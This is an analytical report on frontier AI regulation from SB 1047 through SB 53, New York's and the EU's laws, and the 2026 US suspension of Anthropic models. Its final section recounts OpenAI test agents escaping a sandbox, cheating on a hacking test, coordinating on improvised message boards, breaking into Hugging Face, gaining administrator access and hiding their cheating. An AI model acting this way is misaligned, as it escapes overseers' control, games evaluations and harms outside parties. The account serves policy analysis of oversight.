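No agency had to approve a model. A court could stop a violation, such as a dangerous release, but only after the Attorney General had learned enough to sue. The Attorney General could also seek penalties if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

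Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Some critics feared that developers of open models would be liable for what other people did with those models, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Wiener accepted amendments in August that removed a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for false statements. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill at the end of the month.

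Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. His point about smaller models was a good one. Seventeen days earlier, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small but capable model that the bill would almost certainly have missed. But the bill let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027. In his objection about high-risk settings, Newsom overlooked Anderljung and colleagues' argument that a model can be stolen or used for crime whatever setting its developer intended it for.

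Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what should replace the bill. The group's leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had worked with Guha on the comparison of licensing and its alternatives. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the published safety plans and incident reports but dropped the shutdown requirement and the annual audits.

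## The turn to disclosure laws, 2024 to early 2026

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047. In October 2024, less than three weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill, they published a plan together. Their essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), proposed requiring developers to disclose much more without making them get anyone's approval for their work. California enacted a disclosure law within a year.

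### Why opponents could agree

Ball and Kokotajlo both thought that nobody knew how capable AI would become over the next decade. The people best placed to judge worked for a few companies that had mostly stopped publishing their research. Voters who didn't know what those companies were building might support a clueless law, or fail to demand one when they needed it. Disclosure seemed less likely than other rules to do damage, and more likely to win wide support. They proposed four measures:

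- A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability in one of its models, without explaining how it got there. A federal institute could pass on the news and keep the company anonymous.
- It would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its *safety cases*, its reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve them.
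- The law would protect employees who reported extreme risks or violations.

California later adopted something close to the fourth measure and part of the third. It left out the first, which would have given the earliest warning. Rivals might also have learned from public news of a breakthrough how close they were, which is the danger in some of the racing models.

It was harder to agree on whom such rules should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in July 2025 that the law should regulate companies rather than models, as it often does in banking and insurance. Training computation is getting difficult to count because developers use one model to write training data for another and restart runs that crash. A model above the threshold might help to invent a training method that needs less computation, so that its successor falls below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each of these points,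 but states might settle them differently, and companies could exploit the gaps. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a trigger based on a company's yearly spending on research or computing. They thought the main job of regulation, at least for now, was to reduce disagreement about the risks.

The experts Newsom had asked for advice reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report. Governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, but they may be too late if they wait for proof. The experts proposed a "trust but verify" approach that would let companies use their expertise but require them to publish what they know and have outsiders check it. They recommended protection for whistleblowers and independent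 evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues use most of their historical examples to warn about leaving disclosure to industry. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited smokers' ability to choose and led to expensive litigation. The energy industry had documented the risks of climate change internally, and oil companies misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. Bommasani and colleagues don't assume that AI companies have the same motives.

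These cases are a better argument for compulsory disclosure than for relying on disclosure alone. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by comparing patients, without the manufacturers' help, but outsiders can't study a model that a company keeps to itself. The report's examples of success are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, which all involve binding standards. Pesticide regulation and building codes are closer to licensing than to transparency, because an American company can't sell a pesticide until the government registers it, and a builder usually needs a permit.

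### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He said the law struck the right balance without "submitting to industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that the law would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of addressing demonstrable harms.

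The law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the demanding duties, and all of the law's civil penalties, apply only to large developers.

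The revenue test protects small companies, but it can also exempt well-funded companies that earn little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover such a company, while SB 53's revenue test would spare it the main duties. A state department must recommend changes to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* leaves open whether the department can persuade the legislature to do so.

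The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident counts only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

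A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, and manages internal use. The Act sets no standard for these approaches, so a company can cover outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses any. It must review the framework yearly and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

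Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a system card. They don't have to publish a report while they are only using the model internally or sharing it with evaluators.

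Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them to a secure portal, where members of the public can also report incidents. The developers' summaries are probably the most useful part of the law for dangers that arise before release. But each company decides how thorough its assessments are, and the state sees only the summaries. The Reason Foundation worries that the filings could become a formality unless officials analyse them.

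Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
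3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. If a thief copied the weights of the best model in the world, the developer would have no duty under this Act to report it until the theft led to an injury. The definition in the Act's whistleblower section also includes thefts that cause only property damage, so the drafters considered broader wording workable too. The fourth kind can give an earlier warning, but the developer has to judge whether the deception was serious enough. The break-in of July 2026 fell outside the reporting duty.

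The public learns little from these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep readers from guessing which companies were involved.

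The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take evidence of a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a hard standard to meet, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles have only the state's general whistleblower law.

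Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including making a misleading statement about their compliance or failing to follow their own framework. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

### New York and the European Union

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, was initially tougher than California's law. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that her amendments gave the act largely the same scope as California's law, which contains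 no such ban.

New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust will oversee them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help to review their frameworks, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. California gave this work to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires. However, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, and neither state requires independent audits, though Illinois will (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

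The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models.

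A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They may keep much of this confidential, so the European system relies less on public readers and more on officials.

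| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Main threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million revenue | Largely the same | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
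| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the American state laws it examined. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so the AI Act is partly a form of institutional control.

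The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents may be narrower than it looks. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on how officials interpret the definition of a serious incident. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

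### What companies had disclosed voluntarily

These laws mostly turned existing promises into duties. In July 2023 the White House obtained safety commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more signed later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had made public about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores mean that outsiders had little basis for trusting the companies' security, though they don't prove it was poor, because the researchers could count only what companies had revealed.

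Since 2023, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers out of 100 on how transparent they are about matters such as training data, risk and the effects of their models.

| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the researchers invited companies to submit reports, and several disclosed things they had never published. The researchers then changed many of the questions for 2025, which makes the fall harder to interpret, but several companies did reveal less than before. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, only three of the 13 companies regularly reported incidents. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain all the low scores. IBM is not a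 leader in the most capable models, though, and probably has less to lose by being open.

Safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Since January 2026, a company that released a covered model with a late or missing report would be breaking California law. A computation threshold now determines what counts as a frontier model, rather than the company's opinion. But outsiders usually don't know how much computation a company used, so they would have trouble proving that it owed a report.

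The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, has experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other developers got a D or D−. For the second edition running, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The grades reflect the experts' judgement and do not measure harm, so they are useful mainly for showing how little the published plans had reassured the panel.

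### Promises that companies can rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known voluntary commitment to halt development, promising to pause training of more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up with them. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In effect, it replaced the pledge with commitments to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

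Anthropic gave the familiar reason that a company that pauses alone may achieve little, but that was just as true in 2023. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These exceptions weaken the companies' promises when competition is intense, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

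SB 53 would not have prevented either change. The law can hold a company to the pledges in its statutory framework, but the company can delete a pledge as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

A developer's safety promise is difficult to enforce even while it remains in effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards promised in its safety framework. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for extra safeguards at that level in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also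 work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court. The Act also protects misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but this defence doesn't mention failures to follow the framework. A dispute over such a failure would presumably depend on what the text meant. Disclosure let outsiders find the discrepancy within days of the release, but it could not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because OpenAI had written the promise and then explained what it meant.

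### Evidence for later rules, or a reward for vagueness?

Supporters of SB 53 expect its main benefit to come later, from the evidence it produces. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate such evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, argues that this evidence will help governments avoid regulating too early or dangerously late. Its contributors know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs with interested parties, one at the state office that receives the reports and others at Anthropic and OpenAI.

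The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a serious argument against writing specific safety tests into a statute, since lawmakers in 2023 might have required tests that were obsolete two years later.

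*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire outside evaluators, but removed it before the bill passed.

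This weakness gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 30 days before using it internally, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for 20 days, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Fines are small enough that reputation may matter more, and a company that wants to impress customers or recruits might still make precise promises. But its general counsel could easily argue for removing them.

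SB 53 should work better where it requires specific facts, because a company can't easily be vague about whether outside evaluators took part or when it released a model. The law's list of ten subjects also forces companies to say something about how they protect model weights, on which 11 of the 16 White House signatories had earned no credit. A later law could build on these modest gains by requiring companies to report which tests they ran, on which version of a model and with what results, without specifying the tests in advance. That would leave room for new methods and make companies' reports easier to compare.

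Evidence has been slow to reach the public because the first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and the quarterly assessments of internal use are secret. The studies of breach notices suggest that confidential assessments can still be useful, but confidentiality puts a heavy burden on the officials who read them. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on how the responsible agencies enforced it and what resources they had.

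California began to reconsider the law within a year. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies how to require outside verification of safety frameworks, an emergency shutdown mechanism and wider incident reports, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This fits the supporters' expectation that disclosure would be a first step. But Newsom issued the order in response to a series of break-ins by AI agents, including the one in July that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report.

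## Government control without a licensing law in 2026

While California officials were still collecting their first confidential reports, the federal government began deciding when companies could release their newest models. Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Trump had promised to keep AI regulation light. His administration changed course because of one kind of risk, cyberattacks.

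### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave only selected organisations access, mainly so that they could repair their software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

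In its commentary *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, traces the administration's change of course to this announcement.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May. He put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and technology executives, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The order he signed on 2 June, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. It told agencies to set up this procedure within 60 days:

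1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
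4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners can then use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers gain access to it. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

Because the test measures ability, it can catch a small model trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. But it measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help build a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

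### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an American licence. This applied even to those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so within hours it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

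The two sides later gave conflicting accounts, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) compares in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that the White House was also worried about China's access to Mythos.

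Anthropic had tested both models extensively with American and British officials before release, according to TestingCatalog, a news site.

Commerce most likely relied on its power to send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something that didn't previously require one. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

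The legal difficulty is deciding what Anthropic was exporting. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and a model's weights fit that rule fairly well. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. To cover customers, Commerce had to treat the model's answers, or use of the model from abroad, as exports. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

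Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it said that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial, but the quoted sentence contains no exception.

By then the government had also intervened at OpenAI, without a formal order. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and said it was limiting access at the government's request. It had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

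### Voluntary testing or informal licensing?

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had earlier proposed disclosure rules with Daniel Kokotajlo, thought these events had proved him right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, he argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing regime. He wrote that its main fault was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Ball would prefer to have government-certified auditors check each company against its own safety framework.

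Ball had an interest in the matter, since he had announced earlier that month that he was joining OpenAI, as River Page reported in The Free Press. But the Center for American Progress, which has different politics, reached the same conclusion, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to confirming it. He told a House committee in July that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary procedure.

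No American law forbids releasing a model without approval, so the government's power is closer to a veto it may or may not use than to licensing. This could be worse for a developer than needing a licence, because the developer can't tell in advance what would satisfy the officials.

Before June, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman had already named this style of government "presidential regulation". Presidents use broad powers over security and foreign affairs to regulate business directly, with less procedure and weaker court review than an agency would normally face. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the idea to both June restrictions and note that informal negotiations ended them. Meyer and Sitaraman consider such regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or ordinary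 agency rules.

The description fits, although the letter came from a department, not the president. Kessler confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to. The export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the law usually used to challenge agencies in court. Anthropic could still have raised a constitutional claim, but the dispute ended before any judge ruled on the government's theory. As for stability, the same administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden rule controlling exports of model weights, saying the rule would stifle innovation.

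The strongest defence of the administration is that it may have needed to act quickly and in secret. If a jailbreak really could give foreign attackers a working weapon, a public rulemaking would take far too long, and publishing the details would teach the method to more people. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

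This is a good reason for sending a private letter on 12 June, but a weaker one for keeping the standard secret afterwards. Officials could have said what level of danger justifies a suspension without describing the jailbreak, and let cleared experts review the evidence in confidence. The administration reportedly completed the framework for voluntary testing in early August, when there was no comparable emergency, and still declined to publish it.

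### Whether the risk fell

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published evidence that the June restrictions reduced any risk. Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but the public has seen no assessment comparing Fable before and after the suspension. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or the government dropped its objection to a minor one.

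How much the suspension itself could have achieved depends on whether attackers had an alternative. Suppose that 90% of would-be attackers could simply use another model. Shutting Fable and Mythos down for 18 days would then prevent

0.10 × 18/365 ≈ 0.5%

of the attacks that people would otherwise have made with them in a year, assuming that the attacks were evenly spread. If there were no substitute, the figure would be about 5%. The 90% is invented, but it shows why Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 matters so much. A lasting repair to the safeguards would be worth far more than the suspension.

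The suspension also made some security work harder. Customers who used the models to find flaws in their own software lost access too, and the letter locked out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

The episode showed that the government could take a frontier model out of use within an evening. It could do so only because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The letter didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally.

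Rosenbacke and colleagues would require anyone with the power to order a stop to follow rules of evidence and time limits, allow a fast appeal and publish every override. The public could see none of these safeguards in June. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a February decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export restriction, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This raises the suspicion that officials were punishing a critic, though it doesn't prove it. They could have answered that suspicion by showing that they had applied a published standard to everyone, but they had no such standard.

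Secret criteria may also discourage companies from sharing what they find. If Amazon's report led to the shutdown, the next company that discovers a jailbreak in a partner's model has a reason to hesitate before telling the government.

Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Some members of Congress also want a compulsory process. A House bill introduced in November would require NSA review before release, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

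### The European Commission's first four months

The European Union had written its powers into law beforehand. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Act provides a series of increasingly severe measures:

1. The Commission asks a developer for documents and information, and can fine it for a false or misleading answer.
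2. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the developer to comply or reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. These protections take time, but they would have let Anthropic contest the facts of the jailbreak before an independent body.

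By early December the Commission had used only the first measure. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

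The European Commission's language grew tougher after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman warning on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

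Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Commission had to ask because its officials lacked a full picture. The companies had reported incidents, but the officials had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

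The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet restricted a model or fined an AI developer under the Act, so its powers had no demonstrated effect on risk either.

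Formal proceedings would probably test how far the Act applies inside a developer's laboratory. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act against a developer after an escape but would have much less power to inspect the test beforehand.

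## What each approach caught when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

The break-ins that prompted the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing yet to a real-world test of the two approaches. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A working control would have detected the break-in, alerted someone who could act, or stopped it.

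### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To learn the upper limit of their ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block attacks and ran the models in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. Many of the agents tried to cheat. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and went to get them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack.

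OpenAI published a dated account in a technical report on 26 August.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Tried to reach the internet during training, left each other messages, and eventually got out | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service during the hacking tests | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
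| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got out again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | After another alarm, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, stopped the tests and told the public the next day |

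People at OpenAI had seen unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and an alarm had gone off two weeks before it. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Staff removed the message board when they shut down the service, but the agents built a new one the day after the tests resumed.

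The known damage was modest. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models, according to Scientific American. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with future alerts from the tool.

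| Control | Detected the trouble? | Reported it? | Stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | Yes, several times | To OpenAI staff | Not until a week after the break-in ended |
| Hugging Face's security | Yes | To the public on 16 July | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | It gives nobody that power |
| Federal limits on the release of GPT-5.6 | No known role | No known role | No |
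| Review by METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation | It began afterwards | To the public on 26 August | It had no authority to |

The company the agents broke into stopped them. If they had chosen a company with weaker security, they could probably have continued until 20 July, when OpenAI stopped the tests.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face lost data but nobody was hurt, and three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun.

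The fourth, deception of the developer, doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke it. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is arguable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and its report describes agents that tampered with their records to hide their cheating. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have judged that it did not.

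OpenAI may have mentioned the May and June incidents in its confidential summaries to the state about internal use, but the public can't check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

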